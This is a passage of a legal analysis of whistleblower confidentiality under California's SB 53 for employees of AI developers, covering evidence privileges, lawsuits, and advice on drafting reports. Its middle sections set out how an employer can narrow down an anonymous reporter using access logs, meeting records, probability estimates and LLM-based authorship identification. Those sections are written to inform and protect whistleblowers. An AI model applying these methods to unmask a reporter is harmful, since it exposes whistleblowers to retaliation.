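In *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), a California appeals court explained why the Act's exemptions do not determine what someone can obtain in a lawsuit. Stuart Marylander had been an officer of a nonprofit that bought two hospitals and then defaulted on a state-insured loan. The nonprofit's bankruptcy trustee sued him, alleging that he had hidden how much the nonprofit was overpaying. Marylander blamed the state agency that had insured the loan and asked for its memos to the Governor's office.

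The agency refused, citing the exemption for the Governor's correspondence. The trial judge agreed without reading the memos. The appeals court sent the case back, reasoning that someone defending a lawsuit has a stronger interest in records than a member of the public, who may request them out of "idle curiosity". A state agency that wants to keep its information secret in litigation must rely on the Evidence Code.

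Evidence Code section 1040 protects "official information", meaning information that a public employee acquires in confidence on the job and that the state has not already made public. The protection is absolute if a state or federal statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, the judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for disclosure "in the interest of justice".

SB 53's exemption does not trigger the absolute protection because it does not forbid disclosure. The hotline's duty of confidence probably does trigger it for as long as the duty lasts. OES could also argue that the need-to-know rule forbids disclosure of reports about internal use, but that argument is weaker because the rule guards against "unauthorized" access, and a judge's order is a form of authorization.

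Whether an employee's letter stays confidential will therefore usually depend on the balancing test, which *Marylander* sets out in steps. The agency must first prove that it acquired the information in confidence. The judge then considers how important the information is to the person seeking it, whether that person could get it another way, and how difficult that would be. The judge weighs these factors against the harm to the public from disclosure, and may need to read the document privately to do so.

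The Cal OES page that leads to its portal invites people to "confidentially submit" reports, which should help OES prove that it received them in confidence. The Attorney General's consumer complaint form should make that harder, since it tells people to leave out confidential information. Anyone who reports through that form or by letter should write "I am providing this in confidence" at the top.

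After a bridge under construction near Pasadena collapsed, people suing over the deaths and injuries asked for the files of the state's workplace safety agency, including earlier complaints. The agency argued that nobody would talk to it if its files could be disclosed in court. In *State of California ex rel. Division of Industrial Safety v. Superior Court* (1974), the appeals court upheld the order to disclose. It was "not convinced" that people would stop talking to the agency, partly because the law already protected employees from retaliation for reporting to it.

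A company's lawyers could make the same argument about SB 53, citing its ban on retaliation as a reason for disclosure. The argument is much weaker for contractors, whom the law does not protect, so a judge who follows the 1974 reasoning should be slower to reveal a contractor's identity. The plaintiffs in 1974 also wanted to know what the agency had learned about a fatal collapse, a much more sympathetic need than a company's wish to know which employee complained.

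### The privilege for informers, and reports that allege no violation

Evidence Code section 1041 also lets the state refuse to identify a person who gave it information "purporting to disclose a violation" of law. The informer must have given the information in confidence to a law enforcement officer, to an agency that administers or enforces the law in question, or to someone who was meant to pass it on to one of them. A lawyer who writes to the Attorney General for an unnamed client fits the last description. OES probably qualifies for a report that a company missed an incident reporting deadline, because OES administers the reporting system. An insider who tells OES about some other offense should ask it to forward the report to the Attorney General.

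Because section 1041 uses the word "purporting," the reporter does not have to be right. The billing engineer who alleges a missed deadline is an informer even if the company can show that it filed on time, and whether or not he is a covered employee.

The nerve agent tester alleges no violation, so section 1041 as written does not cover her. *Informant privilege*, a chapter in a handbook on evidence, also says that a person must disclose a violation to count as an informer. Her lawyer could argue that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally and that legislators would not have invited reports of danger without protecting the people who make them. But the privilege is in the Evidence Code, which SB 53 did not amend, and *Marylander* repeats the rule that California courts cannot create new privileges unless the constitution requires one.

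Section 1040 still covers the tester's name, because it protects information that a public employee acquired in confidence and does not require a violation. The balancing test uses nearly the same words under either section. She could also invoke the state constitution's right to privacy, which courts usually apply by weighing interests. But she loses an established rule made for people in her position and has to rely on a general one. If she also honestly suspects a violation, such as a misleading sentence in the company's published risk assessment, she should include it in her report.

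The informer privilege protects the name more than the contents. The California Supreme Court noted in *People v. McShann* (1958) that authorities were divided over protecting the contents, and that some did so only when the contents would tend to reveal the informer. In *People v. Otte* (1989), a sheriff's deputy used an informer's information in a sworn statement to obtain a search warrant but left out the name. The appeals court treated identity as the main thing the law protects. Under the rule some authorities followed, an insider's letter about a test that five people ran could be protected because its contents point to its author.

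Both privileges belong to the state, not the reporter. If the Attorney General decides that naming her would help his case, the balancing test does not protect her, because the state cannot claim either privilege under that test once an authorized official has consented to disclosure. But the state can use the privileges to stop other people from revealing what they know, including officials at an agency that received a copy of her report. Section 1040 does not cover information that the state has officially made public, so reading a letter aloud at a legislative hearing could end the letter's protection in court.

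### When the Attorney General sues the company

In a penalty suit under SB 53, the company's lawyers will probably ask for every complaint that led to the case. The Attorney General can claim both privileges if the insider's letter alleged a violation. He cannot argue that disclosure would hurt his chances of winning the suit, because both sections bar the judge from considering the state's interest in the outcome. He has to argue that exposing this insider would deter others from reporting.

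How well that works depends on what the Attorney General is trying to prove. Suppose he alleges that the company skipped a cyberattack test promised in its framework. The company knows whether it ran the test, and good faith is no excuse for skipping it. Knowing who wrote the report would hardly help the defense, so a judge should protect the writer's identity.

If the Attorney General instead alleges that the company published a false statement about the test, the company can reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. What managers knew then matters. If the evaluator wrote in her letter that she told a manager nobody had run the test, the company needs to know who claims to have had that conversation. The Attorney General may have to name her or prove the manager's knowledge from emails, without her account.

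He cannot avoid the problem by claiming attorney-client privilege for his conversations with the evaluator, because he represents the state, not her. According to *Official-information privilege*, another chapter of the evidence handbook, a 2020 appeals court decision held that section 1040 alone governs the confidentiality of what a public prosecutor's investigation turns up, because prosecutors do not technically have a client.

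A reporter's name can also come up in a lawsuit she didn't anticipate. If an insider answered the Attorney General's call for information about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's lawyers could ask for her message. The same could happen in a private suit by someone a model had harmed, as it did after the bridge collapse.

### When prosecutors bring a criminal case

If an insider reports an ordinary crime, such as managers using a model to break into a competitor's systems, prosecutors can keep her name secret, but doing so can weaken their case. Under section 1042 of the Evidence Code, as printed in the *2011 California Code*, a judge who upholds this privilege in a criminal case must make whatever order or finding against the prosecution the law requires on any issue to which the secret information is material.

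Whether prosecutors can keep an insider's name secret without losing the case depends on what she knows. If she only told police where to find a log, prosecutors can use the log to prove the case without her. Section 1042 also generally lets them keep an informer's identity secret when the defendant challenges a search made under a valid warrant. If she was in the room when the manager gave the order, she could be a material witness, and the manager may need her testimony to defend himself. A judge would then order prosecutors to name her. Prosecutors usually drop the charges at that point, according to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office's guide *Motion to Disclose Informant's Identity*. But the guide is about informers whom suspects might kill, and a prosecutor may be less willing to drop a case to protect someone's job.

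### When the reporter sues for retaliation

An insider who sues over her firing normally gives up her confidentiality, because her complaint names her and she has to prove that her report contributed to the firing. Section 1041 lets informers identify themselves. If she asks for an urgent order to get her job back, SB 53 requires her to serve notice of the request on the company.

If an insider sues, the company's lawyers can demand her copy of the report, her notes and her messages to the state. They can also question her under oath about how she obtained each document and whom she spoke to, which may involve colleagues who helped her. She should consider the risk to them as well as to herself before suing.

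She may also want the state's records. If the company claims that it never knew about her report, an investigator's note of a phone call to her manager could prove that it did. The state might resist under section 1040, but the balancing test would favor her because she would need the evidence and might have no other way to get it.

The public can learn an insider's name once she files the suit. If her lawyer sends a letter proposing a settlement, only the company learns it, so an insider who fears more for her next job than her current one may prefer to start with a letter.

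### Protective orders, sealing and pseudonyms

Judges have ways to limit who sees a name or a document after it enters a case, and they protect against different people.

A protective order limits what the parties may do with evidence they exchange before trial. It is the most useful tool for protecting a reporter's identity in a suit by the Attorney General, because a judge who decides that the company needs her name can allow only its outside lawyers to see it. Those lawyers could investigate her account without telling her manager who she is, although they would find it difficult to prepare a defense without discussing her with anyone at the company. The order protects her much less once she testifies.

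Sealing a document in a court file keeps the public from seeing it. Under California's court rules, a judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see the record, that disclosure would probably harm that interest, and that no less restrictive measure would protect it. Technical details of a dangerous capability and genuine trade secrets are strong grounds for sealing, while an employee's fear for her reputation is a weaker one. A judge who agrees to sealing should limit it to the sensitive passages.

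A pseudonym lets someone sue, or appear in a suit, as Jane Doe. California's civil rights agency asked for one on behalf of an engineer when it sued Cisco over alleged caste discrimination. In 2022 an appeals court held that the agency had to show an overriding interest, much as it would to seal a court record, and told the trial judge to reconsider the request, taking into account possible harm to the engineer's family. An AI insider who has received threats might meet that standard, but one who fears only that future employers will search for her name probably would not.

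A retaliation plaintiff's employer will still know who she is, because it has to know whom it is accused of punishing. A pseudonym keeps her name from the press and other companies.

### Whose secrets Government Code section 11183 protects

*Government Code section 11183* makes it a crime for officials to reveal a company's secrets obtained through subpoenas or written answers to investigators' questions. It protects "the confidential or private transactions, property or business of any person". An officer who breaks it can no longer act in any official capacity in the department.

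In an AI investigation, section 11183 mainly protects the company, because the company's test plans and emails reach the state through a subpoena. An employee sends her letter voluntarily, so an official who tells the company who wrote it has not violated that section.

Lockyer and Stone explained the section with a similarly one-sided example, in which California's political ethics commission had subpoenaed a copy of a private check. They concluded that the commission could not release it. They took "private" to cover things that belong to an individual rather than to the government or the public. That meaning is broad enough to include an insider's papers if the state obtained them by subpoena.

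An insider with documents could therefore ask the Attorney General to subpoena them instead of handing them over voluntarily. The section would then protect the information in them about her private affairs, and she could better defend herself if the company accused her of volunteering its files. The subpoena would not clearly protect her name or anything she had already told the office in a letter. She should arrange it through a lawyer, because she would have to produce everything it demands.

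A later law can override this protection. In *First Amendment Coalition v. Superior Court* (2023), journalists and an open-government group asked for records that the Attorney General had subpoenaed from the Bakersfield police during a civil rights investigation. He withheld them under section 11183. The appeals court ruled against him because a newer law had opened certain police misconduct records to the public "notwithstanding" any other law. SB 53 has no similar provision for AI companies' papers, so section 11183 should still cover them.

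Another criminal law, Government Code section 1098, makes it a misdemeanor for officials to disclose confidential information for money, but only if some other rule already forbids its disclosure. Such a rule protects an insider's name during the hotline's initial review, and perhaps in OES reports on internal use, but it is hard to find one that covers a letter to the Attorney General. An investigator who mentions the letter writer's name to a company lawyer, by accident or to speed up an interview, would probably commit no crime under either section.

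## How an employer can work out who wrote a report

An employer can identify the author of a report without reading it and without any official breaching confidentiality. Once the company learns what the state was told, its own records often show which employees knew that information. California law forbids a developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting, but it probably does not forbid the developer from trying to identify who reported.

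### How a company learns what the state knows

An employer's most likely source of clues is a subpoena. If the Attorney General demands the plan for a cyberattack test of one model, the results, and the approval to release the model to staff, the company can infer what the complaint was about. A demand for every safety test of the past two years would hide the subject better but be harder to enforce.

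An official's questions can reveal more than a subpoena does. If an investigator asks a manager whether anyone warned him on April 14 that the test was missing, the manager learns that somebody described a conversation, and he probably remembers who was there.

Journalists usually ask a company for comment before they publish, and some show it a document to check that the document is real. A lawsuit puts the state's allegations on the public record. If an allegation quotes a remark from a private meeting, the employer has reason to suspect everyone who attended. Allegations that repeat what the company has admitted, such as the figure of more than 80 incidents in the Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, don't help it identify anyone.

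The date of a subpoena can also suggest who wrote the report. A company that receives one in June will think of the people who argued with their managers in April or resigned in May.

### Narrowing 4,000 employees to three

Suppose that the safety evaluator from the earlier examples works for a company with 4,000 employees. She has sent the Attorney General an unsigned letter saying that managers skipped the promised cyberattack test. He subpoenas the test records. The company has not seen the letter, but its security staff can work out who could have known that nobody ran the test:

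- 260 people had permission to open the internal page that lists each model's safety tests.
- 45 of them opened that model's page between its release to staff and the arrival of the subpoena.
- 12 of the 45 attended the meeting where managers approved the release.
- 3 of the 12 objected, either in the meeting or by email afterwards.

The company already has all these records because it uses permissions to protect its files, page logs to catch intruders, and calendars to schedule meetings. Its security staff could finish the search in an afternoon without questioning anyone or alerting the three people left on the list.

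But the employer can wrongly rule out the true author at any step. She might have heard about the missing test over lunch and never opened the page, or kept quiet in the meeting because she planned to write to the state. Someone who objected loudly may have felt that objecting was enough and never sent a report.

### Turning the list into probabilities

A more careful investigator would estimate how likely each employee is to be the author. This requires two numbers for each person: the chance that she knew what the report alleges, and how likely she would be to report it if she knew, compared with a typical colleague. Multiplying them gives each person a score. If one employee wrote the report, the chance that it was a particular person is her score divided by the total for all staff:

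chance that person *i* wrote it = (accessᵢ × likelihood of reportingᵢ) ÷ sum of the same product for all employees

In the table, an employee who objected is ten times as likely to report as a typical colleague. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Chance that each knew | Likelihood of reporting | Chance that the author is in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the meeting and objected | 3 | 100% | 10 | 47% |
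| Attended and did not object | 9 | 100% | 1 | 14% |
| Opened the page but did not attend | 33 | 30% | 1 | 16% |
| Could have opened the page but did not | 215 | 5% | 1 | 17% |
| Everyone else | 3,740 | 0.1% | 1 | 6% |

The three objectors are the most obvious suspects, but each has only about a 16 percent chance of having written the letter, so there is a slightly better than even chance that none of them did. A company that fired one of them for writing it would punish the wrong person about five times out of six.

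One detail in the letter can change these odds a great deal. Suppose the company learns that the letter repeats something a manager said in the meeting. The 12 people who attended heard it, and anyone else could know it only second-hand. If, among people who weren't there, the chance of having heard about it is 5 percent for those who opened the page, 1 percent for those who could have opened it but didn't, and 0.01 percent for everyone else, the probability that one of the objectors wrote the letter rises from 47 to 69 percent. Each objector then has a 23 percent chance of being the author.

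An earlier objection also has a large effect on the odds. In the original calculation, each of the 12 people in the meeting would have had less than a 3 percent chance of being the author if nobody had objected there.

### What SB 53 adds to the company's records

SB 53's notice requirement can give a developer a list of some of its own likely reporters. If the developer informs covered employees of their rights by annual written notice, their acknowledgments amount to a full list of those employees. Displaying the notice at work avoids this, but under the text that LegiScan reproduces, the developer must still make sure that new covered employees and those who work remotely receive an equivalent notice, which gives it a partial list. SB 53 does not prevent a company from avoiding such a list by sending the notice to everyone.

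The roster helps the company most when officials ask about a danger that breaks no law. Only covered employees are protected for reporting such a danger, so the company can guess that one of them wrote to the state. Suppose the company in the example had never promised the test, and 150 people are on its roster: all 12 who attended the meeting, 18 of those who opened the page, 60 of those who could have opened it, and 60 others. If the company considers only these people, the objectors' share rises from 47 to 63 percent, even without the remark.

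At least once a quarter, a large developer's officers and directors receive the dates and text of complaints made through its internal anonymous process. If an employee complains through that process in April and writes to the Attorney General in June, the company could connect the two events. If it later obtains her letter, it can also compare the two texts.

SB 53 also requires a large developer's published framework to cover how it protects unreleased model weights from people inside the company. Recording who opens what is a common way to do that. The more seriously a developer guards against theft of its models, the better its records of who read a test result are likely to be.

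### Three searches and what followed

The search for Reality Winner shows how quickly access records can identify a source. Winner, a contractor at a U.S. government agency, mailed a top-secret intelligence report to a news outlet in May 2017. Her legal position was very different from that of an insider who writes to the Attorney General, because she disclosed classified material to the press. But the agency found her using methods that most companies have.

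The outlet contacted the agency on May 30 and gave it a copy of the document. The FBI agent Garrick (2017) explained in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the document. It examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with the outlet. FBI agents interviewed her at home on June 3, and she admitted mailing the document.

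The affidavit does not describe what the emails were about, and they would have singled her out even if they had nothing to do with the document. The agency's systems had also recorded her searches. A search-warrant affidavit quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* described the searches that led her to the report and noted that she had printed no other intelligence report that month.

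The Intercept could not have named Winner. Its *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) said that the document had arrived anonymously and that the outlet did not know who sent it. The statement also warned that the government's claims were unproven. Winner later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*.

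HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, had much less information to work with. In October 2014, three employees in its treasury department refused to adjust the results of an accounting test. They told human resources and an executive, who helped them raise the matter with senior management. The bank investigated and publicly disclosed the errors in November.

In April 2015 staff of the SEC, the federal financial regulator, sent the bank a voluntary request for documents about the errors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017), the bank assumed that a whistleblower might have prompted the request and began trying to identify one. Only one of the three employees still worked at the bank. A senior executive asked him whether he had gone to the SEC, and then whether he knew who had. In that employee's exit interview, another executive said he believed he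 knew who had "done this" to the company. That executive then questioned the colleague who had taken the employees' concerns to management.

The bank therefore suspected the people who had objected. There may not have been a report at all, since the SEC order does not mention one and the bank's own public disclosure gave the SEC a reason to ask questions.

The search continued after the executive left. When he asked the bank to pay his legal costs under an existing agreement, its lawyer repeatedly sought confirmation that he had not prompted the investigation. The bank asked no other witness for this before paying, and it eventually paid him in full without the confirmation.

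HomeStreet agreed to a $500,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty also covered the accounting violations and severance agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards, so it does not show what the search for the whistleblower alone would have cost. An official said in the SEC press release that companies that focus on finding a whistleblower rather than on whether anyone broke the law were "severely missing the point."

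Barclays, a British bank, tried and failed to identify an anonymous letter writer. In June 2016 a board member received an anonymous letter about the hiring of a senior employee and what the chief executive, Jes Staley, had known. The writer claimed to be a shareholder. A second letter, supposedly from a group of employees, arrived three days later.

Staley believed that a former colleague from outside the bank had written the first letter. He asked the bank's security team to identify the writer, accepted advice to stop, and then restarted the search after misunderstanding an update from the compliance department. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2018), the security team sent the envelope to an employee in the United States, whose contacts there supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. The team then tried and failed to get video of the purchase,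 and it never identified the writer.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, a British banking regulator, fined Staley £321,230 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. It objected to his interference in an investigation in which he had a personal interest, and did not need to show that anybody had suffered retaliation. A fine from the Financial Conduct Authority brought the total to £642,430 (Morrison, 2018, *Barclays boss Jes Staley fined over £600,000*). According to the Bank of England, Barclays also had to tell both regulators every year, until the end of 2020, about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

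Barclays relied on an envelope in its search, while the agency that employed Winner had its own records. Someone inside an AI company is in a position more like Winner's, because the information an insider reports is usually in a file on the company's systems.

### Comparing a report with employees' other writing

A company that obtains the text of a report can compare it with its employees' past writing, of which it has plenty. It already has the text of any complaint made through its own anonymous process, and it might obtain a letter to the state through a lawsuit. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) lists writing stored on an employer's computers among the traces that can expose an author, and gives whistleblowing as an example of when this matters.

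Software can identify an author far more often when it has a database of earlier writing to search. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a program around OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model and asked it to list 20 possible authors of a news article. The list included the true author 1.2 percent of the time when the program had to search the web for candidates, and 78.1 percent of the time when it could search a database of earlier articles by many journalists. An employer with years of its employees' email has a similar database.

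The closest experiment to a workplace search used emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) describes a test with seven possible authors. A simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.143. Two programs meant to disguise an author's style reduced this only to 0.816 and 0.737. But word frequencies also reflect what a person works on, so the method may have relied on employees' jobs as much as their writing style. It would probably do worse with seven people from one safety team who do similar work.

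In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and a list of five possible authors. When the other four worked on related subjects, the best model picked the right person 42 percent of the time, about twice the 20 percent expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11 percent on the same kind of task, but that is worse than chance, so guessing is the fairer comparison.

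The model was less accurate when the candidates were more alike. It could also produce a shortlist, usually of two or three names, which included the true author 84 percent of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. When they were specialists in related subjects, the figure fell to 62 or 52 percent, depending on how the researchers chose them. The researchers used older models whose training ended before the papers appeared, so newer models might do better.

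A tool this accurate could strengthen a company's suspicion about who wrote a letter, but it could not prove it. In the example, the evaluator had a 23 percent chance of being the author once the company knew about the manager's remark. Suppose the company runs the tool on the three objectors and two others from the meeting, and the tool picks her. If the tool's mistakes fall evenly on the other candidates, her chance of being the author rises to about 44 percent. Someone else would still be more likely to have written the letter, though an executive who already suspected her might treat the result as confirmation.

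None of these experiments tested a short formal complaint. People write more stiffly to a government office than to their colleagues, so old emails are an imperfect guide. A lawyer who drafts the letter replaces most of the client's style with their own. In a test with a fixed list of candidates, the list always includes the author, but a company cannot be sure that its own list does.

The facts in a report may be more likely to reveal who wrote it than its style. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had revealed about their work, interests and background. The agent searched the web and correctly named 67 percent of them, and about 90 percent of the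 names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so the results probably overstate the risk to someone careful.

The researchers also tried the agent on interviews in which 33 scientists had described their past research. The AI company Anthropic had published the interviews with some details removed. The agent apparently identified nine of the scientists, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches. Removing obvious identifiers may not help much in general. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that clues in the remaining text can still identify a person.

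Lermen and colleagues point out that how hard a search is depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the right person is among them. An employer has the advantage on both, because it searches its own staff rather than everyone on the internet and can be fairly confident that the author of a report about an unpublished test is or was an employee or contractor.

### Whether California law forbids the search

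SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate for protected reports or to prevent them through a rule, regulation, policy or contract. Quietly checking page logs after a subpoena arrives does neither. No court has considered the question, but a covered employee who discovered such a check would probably have no claim until the company acted against her.

An employee could argue for a broader reading of SB 53 by saying that a company's announced policy of tracing the source of every government inquiry "prevents" disclosure by frightening people out of it. She could also point out that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. The first argument is much weaker against a single search than against a standing policy.

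The other argument is that a large developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can "anonymously disclose" information, and a company that traces the people who use it has arguably failed to do so. This is the better argument, but the requirement does not cover letters to the Attorney General. The penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to violations of this requirement, because it covers duties in the Business and Professions Code and the requirement is in the Labor Code. An employee would have to sue the company herself.

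Federal securities law is stricter. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from taking action to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The SEC found that the bank HomeStreet had violated the rule by trying to identify the supposed whistleblower and suggesting that it might refuse to pay his legal costs. The agency said it knew of no employee who had stayed silent because of the search.

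SB 53 applies only to rules, regulations, policies and contracts, while the SEC's rule covers any action. California's "prevents" is also narrower than the federal "impede," so a covered employee in California might have no case on the same facts. The federal rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would help an AI insider only if her report also concerned a possible securities violation, such as a company misleading its investors about safety.

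One reasonable objection to banning searches outright is that a company that learns of a skipped safety test ought to investigate it. To do that, it must ask who planned the test and who knew that nobody had run it, and those questions lead to the same 12 people. HomeStreet said it wanted to identify the whistleblower to understand what the SEC was investigating.

A workable rule would separate questions that help the company investigate the test, such as "Who was supposed to run this test?", from questions that try to identify who reported it, such as "Did you go to the state?" HomeStreet's executives asked the second kind. A company could also have outside lawyers investigate the test and forbid them to tell managers who they think reported it.

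SB 53 does not specify whether an employee who is asked if she made a report may refuse to answer or deny it. A false denial is risky because the company could fire her and say it did so for lying.

### Using the search as evidence

If a company searches for the reporter and later punishes her, the search can help her case. Under section 1107.1(g), which FindLaw prints as part of the current Labor Code, she must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

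As written, the first stage requires proof that an activity "proscribed by this section" contributed to the company's action, although the section protects reporting. Courts will probably read that phrase as meaning the report, because the end of the same sentence refers to "activities protected by this section."

The hardest part of the first stage is usually showing that the company suspected her. Managers rarely write down their suspicions, but a search for the source leaves records. Suppose that in June the company's security team looks up who opened the test page and emails three names to a vice president. In August the company lays off 200 people, including the evaluator. Her lawyer can demand that email, which would be strong evidence that the company suspected her.

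A suspicion of 16 or 23 percent would be a poor basis for accusing her, but the law requires her to show only that the suspicion contributed to the decision, however unsure the company was.

The second stage depends on evidence from before the search. If the company chose people for layoffs using performance ratings that managers wrote in March, it has a strong answer. Ratings from July would be much weaker evidence, especially if the evaluator's rating had fallen since the previous year. If the company says it fired her for falsely denying that she wrote the letter, she can reply that this reason was not independent, since the company asked the question to identify a protected reporter. A court might accept that, or it might decide that an employer can insist on honesty.

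### Employees who wrote nothing

The law needs to protect people who are wrongly suspected, because if the company in the example dismissed all three objectors, at least two of them would not have written the letter.

Section 1102.5 protects employees whose employer believes they have reported, while section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, protects covered employees only "for disclosing" information. SB 53's legislative findings do not explain the difference. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the older law already contains the same kinds of remedies, including the reversed burden of proof and temporary court orders. The Legislature therefore had a model when it wrote SB 53, but did not include the language about the employer's belief.

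A company could argue that the omission was deliberate. A wrongly suspected employee could answer that firing her frightens the report's actual author just as much, and that judges deciding on a temporary order must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. But it is hard to say that someone who disclosed nothing was punished "for disclosing," so she would probably lose if the letter alleged only a danger.

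Employees who objected to a manager may have another claim. Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who tells "a person with authority over the covered employee" about a violation or a catastrophic danger, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she said. If the company fired her because her objection made it suspect her of writing to the state, then the objection contributed to her dismissal, and she can sue even if she did not write the letter.

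| Person the company punishes | If the letter alleged a violation | If it alleged only a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee who wrote it | Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
| Covered employee who wrote nothing but had objected to a manager on the same grounds | Section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 for the objection | Section 1107.1 for the objection |
| Covered employee who wrote nothing and never objected | Section 1102.5 | Probably neither |
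| Other employee who wrote nothing | Section 1102.5 | Neither |

The employees with least protection are therefore those who only opened the page or sat silently through the meeting.

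## Writing and handling a report so that it points to fewer people

Each fact in an insider's report that few of her colleagues knew makes her easier to identify. She can leave such facts out, and investigators can avoid repeating them to the company. Either precaution can make it harder for the state to check what she reported, so she and the investigators should withhold only the facts that the case can do without.

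Two federal bodies have published advice on this, though it does not bind California's offices. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds helps U.S. House members and their staff work with whistleblowers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear safety, has detailed procedures for handling tips, including tips from nuclear plant workers.

### Choosing which facts to include

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warned in *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) that a whistleblower's information may be known to so few people that "facts are their signature". How she learned the information can also identify her. *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy*, a template for House offices, lists this among the details that may need protection.

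Suppose the safety evaluator from the earlier examples writes this first draft:

> On April 14, in the meeting that approved Model K for staff use, I told our head of research that nobody had run the autonomous cyberattack test. He said we would "do it after launch." My trial on April 9 suggested that the model could attack a power grid without human direction.

Anyone at the company who read this would know who wrote it. She could keep the manager's remark and remove herself:

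> In April, managers approved Model K for staff use, although nobody had run the autonomous cyberattack test that the company promised in its published framework. At the approval meeting, a manager said the company would run the test after launch.

Or she could include only what the company's records should confirm:

> In its published framework, the company promises to run an autonomous cyberattack test before staff use a model widely. Hundreds of staff have used Model K since April, but nobody ran the test before then. The test plan, any results and the release approval should confirm this.

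The table uses the invented numbers from the earlier example and assumes that the company obtains the text.

| Version | Who probably wrote it | What an investigator can check | What he loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | The evaluator | Everything, though asking about the conversation or the trial would expose her | Nothing |
| Version with the remark | About a 90 percent chance that it was one of the 12 people at the meeting; 23 percent that it was the evaluator | The test records, and what the others at the meeting heard | Her warning and her trial |
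| Records-only version | About a 60 percent chance that it was one of the 12; 16 percent that it was the evaluator | The framework, the release date and the test records | Her warning, her trial and the manager's remark |

The records-only version is best for reporting the skipped test, because the state doesn't need the remark to prove that the company skipped it. The remark would matter more if the company had also claimed publicly that it ran the test, since the case would then depend on what managers knew.

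Neither rewrite mentions the power grid trial, which is her only evidence of a danger. Vaguer wording would not help if she was the only person who ran the trial or saw the result. If she first tells her team the result as part of her normal work, more people could be the source of the report. Otherwise, she has to decide whether the danger is serious enough to justify the risk of exposure.

She should leave out identifying details but never change them. An investigator who looks for a meeting on a false date will find nothing and may conclude that the whole report is false.

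California lets either office forward an insider's report, so she should use a separate sheet for her job, how she knows about what she is reporting, and her name, if she gives it. The office can then forward the allegation without that sheet, although SB 53 doesn't require it to leave the sheet out.

### Attaching documents

A document makes a report much easier to believe, but it can also identify the sender. A file may contain its author's name and tracked changes, and a photo may record where it was taken. Removing this information protects the reporter but can make it harder for an investigator to tell whether the file is genuine. It also doesn't erase the company's record of who downloaded or printed the document. Investigators used a record like this to narrow their search for Reality Winner.

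Describing the document and letting the Attorney General demand it is safer than sending a copy. "The cyberattack test results for Model K" is specific enough, while an exact file name might suggest that the reporter had recently opened the folder. But investigators will then have no copy to compare with what the company hands over, so if the company withholds the document or has deleted it, they may never find out.

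The law also protects copying documents less than it protects describing them. California's *§ 1107.1* (2025) forbids retaliation for "disclosing" information and does not mention taking files. A company that fired the evaluator could argue that it would have fired anyone who copied confidential documents, but it would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Even if a judge temporarily ordered the company to keep her, the company could still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. No court has decided whether copying a file to report it counts as unrelated.

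Other laws create further risks:

- The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects some confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but it does not excuse getting the material through unlawful access.
- Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and copy data from it without permission. It has an exception for acts within the scope of an employee's job, but sending files to a personal account would be hard to fit within it.

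Courts sometimes accept that a whistleblower had good reason to take documents. After Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, copied bank files and went to regulators, the bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge allowed his whistleblowing defense to go to trial. But he spent years in court, and an AI insider might not get the same result.

An insider should therefore avoid opening files she has no work reason to see, using a colleague's login or sending company files home. If she already has company documents outside work, she should ask a lawyer before deleting or sharing them. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* likewise advises House staff to recommend that whistleblowers consult a lawyer before sharing restricted documents.

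She can describe what she remembers without taking anything. She can explain how a model helped with a nerve agent without including the instructions it gave.

### When to send the report, and from which device

If the reporter waits a few weeks before writing, the timing of a subpoena is less likely to cast suspicion on people who recently argued with their managers, and more colleagues may have heard about the missing test. Meanwhile, though, memories fade, the company may delete old messages, and staff keep using the untested model. If the danger is immediate, she should not wait.

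Waiting can also weaken her legal protection. A report she sends after the company fires her cannot have contributed to the firing. If she already has reasonable cause for her belief and expects layoffs, she should report before they happen.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends that whistleblowers act on their own time, with their own resources and over secure communication platforms. For an AI employee, that means using a device her employer doesn't manage, away from the office network. A personal phone isn't safe if it has the company's management software on it.

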